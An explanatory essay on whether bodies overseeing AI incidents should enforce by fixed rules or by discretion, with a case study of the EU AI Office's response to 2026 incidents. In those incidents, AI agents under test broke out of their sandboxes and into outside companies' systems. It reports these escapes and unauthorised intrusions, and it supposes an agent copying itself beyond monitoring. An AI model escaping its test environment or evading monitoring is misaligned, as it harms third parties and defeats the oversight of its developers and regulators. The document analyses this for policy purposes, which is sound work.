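# Rule-based and discretionary enforcement by bodies that oversee AI incidents

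## Rules, discretion and the decisions an incident body makes

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to causing it. When the effects cross a border, a national regulator, an international organisation or a panel set up by governments and companies has to decide whether and how to respond. Its enforcement is rule-based if it follows criteria it published beforehand, and discretionary if it weighs each case as it comes. Economists and lawyers have debated this choice for decades, mostly in relation to central banks, immigration offices and competition authorities, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI. Enforcement bodies often have to judge those they depend on, and this problem is especially serious for a body that oversees AI. It may have to judge the conduct of its powerful members, meaning the states and companies it depends on for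 votes, money, information or access to a market.

### Five decisions after one incident

Suppose a company tests the hacking skills of an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. The engineers think they have cut the test off from the internet, but they have left one connection open. The agent uses it to enter the systems of a software firm in another country, where it copies customer records until the test ends. Some of the customers are hospitals, but nobody is harmed. This incident is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm and did not. The example is hypothetical, though AI agents did get out of tests and into real companies' systems in 2026.

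An incident leads to five decisions: whether the company must tell the overseeing body (notification), how serious the event was, whether the body will investigate, whether the company broke an obligation (which a formal finding of breach would record), and what measure, if any, the company should face. The body's designers can settle each one by rule or leave it to judgement. The wordings below are illustrations.

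| Decision | Fixed by rule | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer reports within 72 hours whenever its system runs commands on an outsider's computer without permission | The developer reports events that it considers serious |
| Severity | Points for machines entered, records copied and hours of access add up to a level from 1 to 5 | A panel reads the file and picks a level |
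| Investigation | Level 3 opens an investigation | The board votes on whether to open one |
| Finding of breach | Running a hacking test with a live internet connection breaches the duty | Failing to take reasonable care breaches the duty |
| Measure | A first breach brings a 90-day halt to such tests | The board chooses a response that it thinks proportionate |

A body can combine rules and discretion. For example, it might require companies to report automatically and then decide everything else case by case. It can also decline to impose a measure after finding a breach, or act without finding one, for instance by telling every developer to close the loophole that the agent used. At almost any point, it can escalate the case, which means passing it to a higher or international level.

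A company faces a measure for a breach only if the case gets through all five decisions, so one wrong decision can stop it. If each decision were correct nine times in ten, independently of the others, a case that deserved a measure would get through all five about 59 per cent of the time. Replacing two of the five with rules that always worked would raise this to 73 per cent. The gain may be smaller in practice, because people who want to influence the outcome will focus on the decisions still left to judgement. If level 3 automatically opens an investigation but the panel picks the level freely, a member that wants no investigation will argue for level 2.

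### What the terms mean

A rule specifies in advance what follows from stated facts, as the 72-hour reporting duty in the table does. A standard uses general terms, such as "serious" or "reasonable care", leaving whoever applies it to decide what they mean. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a requirement that advanced AI systems be "safe and secure". It calls such requirements principles and places them at the opposite end of a spectrum from rules, where the right point can differ between requirements and change over time.

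In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of how to write laws, the legal scholar Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, and an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Either can be simple or complex. A severity table with forty entries is a rule, just as a speed limit is, while "take reasonable care" is a standard that is simple to state but may take a panel weeks to apply.

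Discretion is the power to choose whether and how to act on a given set of facts. It can remain after everyone agrees on what the words of a rule mean. For example, a board may accept that a break-in was serious and still be free to do nothing about it.

A threshold is the measured level at which a rule applies. For example, the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A trigger is the event or finding that obliges or allows a body to take its next step, and it need not involve a number. In the invented case, the arrival of the company's report could trigger severity scoring, and a score of level 3 could trigger an investigation.

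An override is a decision to depart from the published criteria. For example, an incident is level 3 in the table, but the board declines to investigate because the police in the second country have already begun. If the override is honest, the board treats the next such case the same way. If the board makes the exception only for a company whose government pays much of the board's budget, that is selective enforcement, which means treating like cases differently for reasons outside the criteria.

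### When a rule repays the cost of writing it

Kaplow's analysis of rules and standards depends on who works out what good conduct is, and how often. Rule-makers do this once, with some effort. Under a standard, each developer has to guess what the panel will think, and each panel has to work out the answer again. Rules therefore tend to work better where similar cases come up often, and standards where cases are rare or unlike one another. Rules have a further advantage in Kaplow's account, because people who can easily find out what the law demands are more likely to follow it, whereas a standard gets its content too late to guide the conduct in question.

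If a rule takes F more staff days to write than a standard and saves c days on every case, it saves time overall once the number of cases, n, is large enough that n × c exceeds F. In an invented example, a severity table takes 200 more staff days to write than the word "serious" and saves ten days per incident. It breaks even after 20 incidents, or two and a half years at eight incidents a year. If AI systems change so much in 18 months that the table no longer fits them, it will have covered only 12 incidents and saved 120 days, and the body would have done better with the standard.

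This is the main economic case against detailed rules for AI, and Schuett and colleagues accept much of it. They argue that rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting with broad principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, urgently building up regulators' capacity, and moving towards rules over time. They say this advice assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed instructions. If those assumptions are wrong, they say, relying more on rules might be better.

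None of their seven assumptions concerns a company or state pressuring the regulator. They also focus on what developers must do, which in the table above bears mainly on notification and breach. Rules about severity, investigation and measures bind the overseeing body itself, and for these the cost of drafting is only one consideration. Kaplow's reasoning most favours a standard for the rarest incidents, but those are also likely to be the most serious, when the body has the least time to think and its members have the most at stake in the decision.

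### Why a body free to decide afresh cannot bind itself

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued for rules even when the policymaker knows how the economy works and wants what society wants. They showed that if such a policymaker always picks the best action for the current situation, society can still end up worse off than if the policymaker had followed a rule. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this was surprising because the problem arises even when all households are identical, with no greedy despot or conflicting interests to explain it.

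Their plainest example is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. If the government could commit to building no dams or levees, nobody would build houses there. Patents work in a similar way. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everybody use it for free, but if the government allowed this every time, there would soon be fewer inventions.

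The mathematics of the two-period case shows where the loss comes from. Social welfare S depends on people's decisions x₁ and x₂ and on the policies π₁ and π₂ in the two periods. People's decisions respond to policy according to the functions X₁ and X₂, and in the first period they respond to the policy they expect in the second. A policymaker who waits until the second period treats x₁ as past and chooses π₂ so that

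∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan made in advance has to satisfy a longer condition, with this term added to the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

The extra term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do beforehand. It is zero only if people's early decisions do not respond to the policy they expect, or if those responses do not affect welfare. Otherwise, a policymaker who decides afresh leaves this effect out. Kydland and Prescott applied this to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expect. A government free to choose its policy afresh is always tempted to create such unexpected inflation, but people come to expect it, and the country gets the inflation with no fall in unemployment.

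An incident body is in a similar position to the government with the flood plain. Suppose, with invented figures, that sealing the hacking test properly costs the developer 3. Without the seal, the agent breaks out and does damage of 10 to other people. A 90-day halt to testing costs the developer 5 and its customers 2. After the break-in, a body that considers only the case before it sees that a halt would cost 7 and repair nothing, so it doesn't impose one. A developer that expects this leaves the test unsealed and saves 3, while outsiders bear the 10. If a halt were certain to follow a break-in, the developer would seal the test, because spending 3 is better than losing 5. The total cost would then be 3, and the body would never have to impose the halt.

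The argument has limits. A body that hears many cases can build a reputation for firmness without any published rule, because it knows the next developer is watching. That works less well if serious cases are years apart and the officials have changed in between. Kydland and Prescott also assumed a single agreed objective, which an international body seldom has, so in practice it faces disagreement about its purpose as well as the pull towards leniency. And a rule commits a body only if changing the rule is harder than breaking it. For this reason, Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that anybody can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress's fiscal and monetary rules take effect only after a two-year delay.

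Simplicity carries over well to AI, but the two-year delay and the emergency exception fit less well. The delay is long for a technology that changes within months, and almost any grave AI incident could plausibly be called an emergency. If the board itself can declare emergencies, it would regain much of the discretion that the rule removed.

### Rules that catch too much, too little or just miss

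A rule uses facts that are easy to check in place of the harm people care about, and the two never match exactly. Suppose every unauthorised command on an outside computer counts as an incident. The rule would cover an agent that opened a misaddressed file and closed it again, but not one that stayed on its developer's network and copied itself out of reach of the monitoring software. Drafters can add exceptions and categories, but each one makes the rule harder to write and follow. A competent and honest panel would sort both cases correctly under a standard such as "serious".

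Thresholds are also open to avoidance, because the people they govern know where they are. In France, where many duties on employers long began at 50 employees, economists have found unusually many firms with 49. An AI developer might end a training run just below 10^25 operations and make up for the lost ability by letting the finished model compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. Companies can do something similar after an incident. If level 3 begins at 100 machines, a company can report one intrusion as two of 60 machines each, or count the machines in a way that yields 95.

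Staying below a threshold is sometimes what its drafters wanted. A developer that shuts an agent down after 50 machines because the threshold is 100 has reduced the danger. The rule fails when the measured quantity falls but the danger does not. A body can reduce this problem by measuring several things at once, adding up related events, or keeping a power to act below the threshold, though this last option reintroduces discretion.

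Automatic consequences can also discourage reporting. If every reported break-in automatically triggers a 90-day halt, an engineer who discovers a harmless near miss has a strong reason to keep quiet. It may therefore make sense to combine a strict rule on notification with a lenient or flexible rule on the measures imposed on companies that report promptly.

### The law against tying one's own hands

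English law often prevents a regulator from following its criteria every time, even if Kydland and Prescott have convinced it to announce that it will. Where Parliament has given a public authority discretion, the authority must keep exercising it. The courts can strike down a decision if the official fettered that discretion, meaning that they applied a policy without being willing to consider an exception.

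*British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), a leading House of Lords authority, concerned a company that had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders costing some £20 each and applied for investment grants. The Board of Trade had discretion to award the grants, but its policy was to refuse them for items under £25. The Law Lords let the refusal stand. Lord Reid accepted that a ministry with many similar applications may develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it will still listen to anyone with something new to say.

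A recent immigration case shows that the principle has real force. Jeanell Hippolyte applied to settle in Britain under the Windrush Scheme, which the government created in 2018 for Commonwealth citizens who had arrived many years earlier and for some of their children. She did not meet the requirement of continuous residence, and the Home Office refused her without considering whether to waive it. The High Court held that this was unlawful but gave her no remedy because it thought the answer would very probably have been the same. The Court of Appeal allowed her appeal. According to Capsticks' *Discretion restated* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, the appeal judges held that the High Court had wrongly tried to predict how the minister would use a discretion that belonged to the minister alone, but they accepted that the application might still fail. In the lead judgment in *Hippolyte,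 R (on the application of) v Secretary of State*, Lord Justice Singh (2025) also recalls that a policy may use absolute words as long as officials are in fact prepared to make exceptions.

English law also holds public authorities to their published policies. In *R (on the application of A) v Secretary of State*, Supreme Court judges Sales and Burnett (2021) explained that such policies help officials treat similar cases alike and give the public a standard to hold them to. A policy can create a legitimate expectation, which the courts will enforce unless the authority shows that departing from the policy is a proportionate way to serve a competing public interest. *Security, the Sussexes and Sir Geoffrey's Judgments* (Luo, 2025) traces the related duty to follow a policy unless there is good reason not to, and cites Lord Steyn's description of policies as "soft laws" on which citizens may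 rely.

EU law gives more weight to what a body has said it will do. Smulders (2009), in *Institutional Aspects of European Commission Guidance in the Area of Antitrust Law*, discusses a Court of Justice ruling on the European Commission's guidelines for fining companies that break competition law. The Court held that the Commission had limited its own discretion by publishing the guidelines, and that it risked breaching the principles of equal treatment and legitimate expectations if it departed from them. A later judgment allows the Commission to depart from them in individual cases if it gives reasons that are consistent with equal treatment. The Commission has sometimes worded its guidance to keep more discretion. Smulders notes that its guidance on which abuses by dominant companies to pursue first lets it adapt the approach wherever that seems reasonable in a given case.

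English courts start from a regulator's duty to keep an open mind and EU courts from its duty to keep its word, but both let it depart from its own rules if it gives reasons. An AI regulator with discretion under a statute could publish the whole rule-based column of the table above and follow it in nearly every case, as long as it considered each company's request for an exception. If legislators want the 90-day halt to apply without exception, they have to put it in the statute, so that the regulator has no discretion over it. A body created by treaty is governed by that treaty, not by these courts, but its founders also have to choose whether to write the rule into the treaty or leave it to the body's own policy.

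The duty to listen protects an applicant whose case the drafters never imagined, but it also exposes the body to pressure from the largest companies and states, which can afford the best lawyers to argue that their case is special. Requiring the body to publish its reasons for every override would not stop them from asking for exceptions, but it would let outsiders compare the exceptions the body grants with those it refuses.

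### How powerful members exert influence

Voting is the most visible way for a board member to influence a decision. A member can vote against an investigation and persuade its allies to do the same. A member with a veto, such as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, can stop a decision alone. How easily a member can block an investigation by voting also depends on the default. If an investigation needs a majority to open, a member that opposes it needs only to keep enough colleagues undecided or absent. If the investigation opens automatically unless a majority objects, the member has to object on the record and persuade enough colleagues to do the same.

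Financial pressure works more slowly. The United States paid about 22 per cent of the budget of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, until the agency's members admitted Palestine in 2011. US laws from the 1990s then required it to stop paying. The members knew of those laws when they voted, so financial pressure does not always succeed, but the agency had to operate without the money. An AI body funded by a handful of governments or developers would face the prospect of losing funding each time it opened an investigation into one of them.

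With AI, information may matter more than either. The developer has the logs, the model and the engineers who understand both. Schuett and colleagues list regulators' limited expertise and access to information among their starting assumptions. In the invented break-in, the body would rely on the company that ran the test to say how many machines the agent entered, unless the victim or its government had noticed independently. A company can delay handing over records, or give fuller access to a body that treats it leniently. It can thereby influence the decisions on notification and severity, on which the other three depend. A rule gives little protection against this, because applying a rule to false figures consistently produces false answers.

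The last channel is retaliation. A state can threaten to impose tariffs or sanctions or to leave the organisation, and a company can threaten to withdraw a service that a member country relies on. In 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whose investigation in Afghanistan extended to American personnel. Threats on that scale are rare and usually unnecessary. Officials who can guess how a powerful member will react may lower a severity score by one level without any call from a minister, and the lower score will look like an honest judgement in the file.

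Where members are unequal in power, the strongest practical reason to prefer rules is that anyone can see a departure from simple, public criteria. Under a bare standard, outsiders would need dozens of comparable cases to tell leniency towards the powerful from ordinary disagreement. Rules are still open to pressure when the drafters choose the threshold, when the company supplies the facts, and when the board considers an override.

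### A worked example with invented numbers

Whether a rule or a panel makes fewer mistakes depends on how far the panel gives way to pressure from powerful members. Suppose 20 of 100 incidents deserve a response, and 10 of those 20 involve powerful members. Under a published rule, the body responds to 16 of the 20 and acts wrongly on 8 of the other 80. A panel free of pressure responds to 18 of the 20, nine that involve powerful members and nine that don't, and acts wrongly on 4 of the other 80. A panel under pressure responds to only x of the 10 deserving cases that involve powerful members, while its other results stay the same.

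| Method | Deserving cases caught | Deserving cases missed | Wrong responses | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Panel free of pressure | 18 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Panel under pressure | 9 + x | 11 − x | 4 | 15 − x |

The rule and the panel under pressure tie when 15 − x = 12, that is, when x = 3. The panel can therefore give way in six of the nine powerful cases it would otherwise have caught and still make no more errors than the rule. The margin is this wide because of the rule's eight wrong responses, and it narrows if missing a serious incident is worse than acting on a minor one. If each missed case counts double, the rule scores 2 × 4 + 8 = 16 and the panel scores 2 × (11 − x) + 4 = 26 − 2x. They then tie at x = 5, so the panel can give way in only four of the nine cases.

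If a missed case counts w times as much as a wrong response, the panel and the rule tie when the panel acts on x = 7 − 4/w powerful cases. With w = 4, x is 6. The tie never reaches 7, because a panel that acts on seven powerful cases catches 16 cases in all, as many as the rule, with half the wrong responses. If a wrong response counts twice as much as a missed case, the panel does better even if it acts on no powerful cases. Choosing between the two therefore requires a view on how much pressure the panel will face and on which mistake is worse, and people who agree about the pressure may still disagree about the mistakes.

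Even when the panel and the rule make the same total number of errors, the panel can treat members less equally. At x = 3, the panel acts on nine of the ten deserving cases involving ordinary members but only three of the ten involving powerful members. If the rule's misses are split evenly between the two groups, it acts on eight of the ten in each. Members who see the panel's record may stop reporting their own incidents to it, and the error count does not include this effect.

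The example also favors the rule by assuming that pressure cannot affect it. If powerful members hid three of their cases from the rule by withholding figures, its errors would rise from 12 to 15. A panel with its own sources of information would then make no more errors than the rule, even if it never acted against a powerful member.

A different simplification, holding the number of incidents at 100 whatever the body does, favours the panel. In Kydland and Prescott's model, developers would adjust their behaviour to the enforcement they expect. If powerful members took less care because they expected leniency, and their deserving cases doubled from 10 to 20, a panel that still acted on three in ten would miss 14 of them instead of 7. Its total errors would rise from 12 to 19.

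## The EU AI Office and the AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, much as in the invented example. The AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. National authorities enforce most of the EU's AI Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for these models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Act requires developers to report serious incidents and leaves almost every later step to the Commission's discretion. By 6 December 2026 the Commission had sent both companies questions but had not opened formal proceedings against either.

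### What the agents did

OpenAI disclosed in July that agents running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. More than 700 agents took part, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* in the Portuguese business newspaper ECO. The Next Web reported that they reached the computers running Hugging Face's live service. The attack also affected customers in the EU, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises.

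On 30 July Anthropic said its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Public accounts of these intrusions mention no deaths or injuries, so whether they were incidents or near misses depends on how seriously one takes unauthorised access itself. California considered the Hugging Face attack serious enough to sue OpenAI over it in November, when the EU was still gathering information.

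### Duties and choices in the AI Act

The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its term for the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm across the EU. Two later European Commission regulations add procedures. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets up a Scientific Panel of outside experts, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers evaluations and fines. The table marks each step as a duty or a choice.

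| Step | Where it is laid down | Who acts | Duty or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a serious incident | Article 55 | Developer | Duty |
| Report within a fixed number of days | Code of Practice | Developer that has signed | Voluntary commitment |
| Send the AI Office a qualified alert | Article 90 | Scientific Panel | Choice |
| Decide within two weeks whether to act on the alert | 2025 regulation | AI Office | Duty to decide, free choice of answer |
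| Request information | Article 91 | Commission | Choice |
| Supply the information | Article 91 | Developer | Duty |
| Evaluate a model | Article 92 | AI Office | Choice |
| Give access for the evaluation | Article 92 | Developer | Duty |
| Request safety measures or withdrawal | Article 93 | Commission | Choice |
| Open formal proceedings | 2026 regulation | Commission | Choice |
| Impose a fine | Article 101 | Commission | Choice |

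### When a developer has to report

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. A break-in is not on the list, so the Hugging Face attack would count only if it led to one of these results, for example if the agents took personal data in breach of data protection law.

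The Commission has drafted guidance on the definition, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the draft does not cover the separate reporting duty on developers of the most capable models. *Article 55* requires these developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", which is another standard.

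The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that gives developers one way to comply with the Act, replaces the standard with fixed deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They have 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights law. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The five-day category includes cyberattacks, so a company that follows the Code has a deadline for reporting a serious break-in, even though the Act's own list doesn't include break-ins.

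The Code also makes early reporting easier. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories may leave gaps in a first report if they record what is missing, and a report is not an admission of fault. A near miss alone does not start a reporting deadline, since near misses appear only among the background data that accompany a report on a serious incident.

### What the Commission may do next

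Under *Article 91*, in the amended text on the Commission's website, the Commission "may" ask a developer for documents and other information it needs to judge compliance, and the developer "shall" supply them. The request must give a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states.

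When the Commission evaluates a model under the 2026 regulation, it can ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. With this access, the Office could rerun a failed test instead of relying on the company's account of it, though it could not recover records that the company never kept.

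Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request measures "where necessary and appropriate", a very open standard. The article lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and legal representatives in the EU. But it oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duties to manage systemic risks and report incidents. To make OpenAI change how it tests agents, the Commission would probably have to evaluate a model first and find a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Under the article, it could instead restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled.

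A case can also end by agreement. The developer may offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case without a formal finding that they broke the rules. The AI developer would likewise be bound by its commitments without such a finding.

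The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission "may impose" fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face anything from no fine to €600 million for the same breach. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what the company committed to under the Code, but the Act has no table of amounts.

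The Commission can impose a fine only through formal proceedings, and the 2026 regulation sets neither a criterion nor a deadline for opening them. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation, including a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. For conduct in July 2026, it could impose a fine as late as July 2036, or later if a court case paused the time limit.

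Once proceedings are open, the Commission has less freedom. It has to give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and if it sees no grounds for a fine, it has to close the case by a formal decision. If it never opens proceedings, it does not have to issue one. A Commission that wanted to avoid a confrontation would therefore find it easiest to stop after asking questions. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can also act much faster than the normal procedure allows, by keeping a model off the market before opening proceedings, based on an initial view of the evidence.

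### The Scientific Panel's alert

The qualified alert is the closest thing to an automatic trigger in this system. It is a reasoned warning from the Scientific Panel that obliges the AI Office to make a decision. The panel may send one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists its 60 members, including Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper on principles and rules discussed above. Members must be independent of AI developers, and the Commission appoints them for renewable two-year terms.

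An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60. The regulation counts members, not votes cast, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. An alert would fail, for example, if members voted 30 to 15 in favour and the rest were absent. The panel may also vote by silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object, and absences would then help the alert. To request only that the Commission obtain information from a developer, the panel needs the support of a third of its members, or 20.

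The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. If it decides not to use them, it must close the alert. It must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but the regulation does not mention reasons for closing an alert. The Office can also ask the panel for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel provides it. The Office could use these requests to delay its decision.

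Even a weak deadline might have mattered in 2026. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. If it had sent a complete alert that day, the Office would have had until 23 October to decide whether to act. The Office could have met that deadline with a single request for information, because the rule limits the time it has to decide but lets it choose a mild response. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions the meeting but no alert. This is only weak evidence that no alert was sent, since the panel sends its alerts through a secure channel.

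In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its own enforcement powers began (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). But the panel had only "recently held its first meeting" when the Commission announced the start of enforcement a year later (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), so it can have done little to fill the gap.

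### From the July briefings to December

Both companies told the Commission about their break-ins before they told the public. Officials confirmed this on 31 July and said they would see whether they needed to "follow up more formally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet compel answers. The Act's duties for these developers had applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, after both disclosures. A company fined for its conduct in July could therefore object to the timing as well as to the Act's scope.

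The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the Office, and 29 August was a Saturday. One set of requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

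Accounts of what happened in October differ. Euronews reported on 14 October that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the break-ins, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Bloomberg also dates the Commission's questions about the break-ins to October. But *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a speech in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described requests on the same three topics as in August. One of the questions on security was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

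In November Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent the two companies more questions on Friday 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. If the Office had not formally asked those questions before, it did so 14 weeks after officials confirmed the briefings.

Virkkunen's explanation for the new questions also shows how little a reporting duty can achieve by itself. She told ECO and the other journalists that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Even a two-day deadline does not help in such cases, because it starts to run only when the company learns of the incident. The panel's experts had warned in October that many incidents might be going unreported.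 The Office has set up a tool for whistleblowers, which could reveal some of these incidents if somebody inside the company has noticed them.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a report on the French technology site KultureGeek. On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. It was still assessing them on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

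### Whether the Act covers a test

All these powers depend on whether the Act applies to the break-ins. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, explains the exemption for research. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release from the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8) excludes the same activities from the Act's scope.

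Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thinks the Act was not written with escapes from tests in mind, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an escaped agent into service. A Commission official, who spoke anonymously, agreed that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

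The comparison is a good argument for having such a law, since people outside a laboratory need protection whatever the virus was for. It is less convincing as an interpretation of the current law, because the exemption, as IAPP quotes it, depends on what a model is used for and whether it has reached the market, and has no exception for experiments that go wrong.

The Commission may do better to rely on Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources said that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The violation would then be poor preparation for the test, and the Commission would not have to show that an escaped agent was on the market. But Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models as the Act defines them, and that definition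 excludes models still in development.

The answer may therefore differ between models. The Next Web identified one of OpenAI's two models as Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, an exemption for unreleased models would be hard to apply to it, although Euronews described the incidents as happening before the models reached the EU market. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for some purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. Even so, the Commission would have to show that a company running a test has put a system into service, a claim that Scannell rejects.

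If Scannell is right, the Act did not require the companies to report the break-ins, and their briefings in July were voluntary. If the official is right, the Commission's next steps all depend on whether a break-in had an "impact on the EU market", and one company might meet that test while the other does not. The attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's three intrusions had such an effect, and the Commission has asked both companies whether their break-ins affected organisations based in the EU. The Commission could end up having a good reason to act against OpenAI alone, but outsiders will find it hard to distinguish that from favouritism unless it publishes the criterion first. A company that disagrees with a decision can challenge it in the EU's courts, which will make the final ruling on scope.

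### What may be influencing the Commission

The Commission may lawfully choose whether to open a case, so outside pressure could change its choice without producing a decision that anyone could challenge. The most obvious source of pressure is the United States, because both developers are American and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case, he threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. That December, his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the country.

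Some evidence suggests that trade relations with the United States have affected the timing of EU enforcement. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the EU's trade commissioner had held up the Google fine while Brussels waited for the United States to lower its tariffs on European cars. But the Commission imposed the fine within days, and it has continued to fine large technology companies since. An Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported billions of euros in fines in the last week of July 2026 alone.

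The evidence that American pressure has affected the AI cases is much weaker. Bloomberg wrote that formal investigations could escalate tensions with the United States, but this prediction does not explain why the Commission had not opened them earlier. Neither Bloomberg nor Euronews (as summarised in Bot Mutiny) cites an official or a document to show that the Commission delayed or softened anything for this reason. The Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, also demanded documents from both companies on 14 October, according to an Axios report described in Bot Mutiny. This may make it harder for the US government to portray an EU case as an attack on American business.

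A shortage of staff could explain the slow pace equally well. Before the new powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and the Commission announced 38 more people for the Office at the end of July. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. A small team busy with its first requests to dozens of companies might well need 14 weeks to get to detailed questions about the break-ins. But this too is conjecture, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether a body lacks staff or the will to act.

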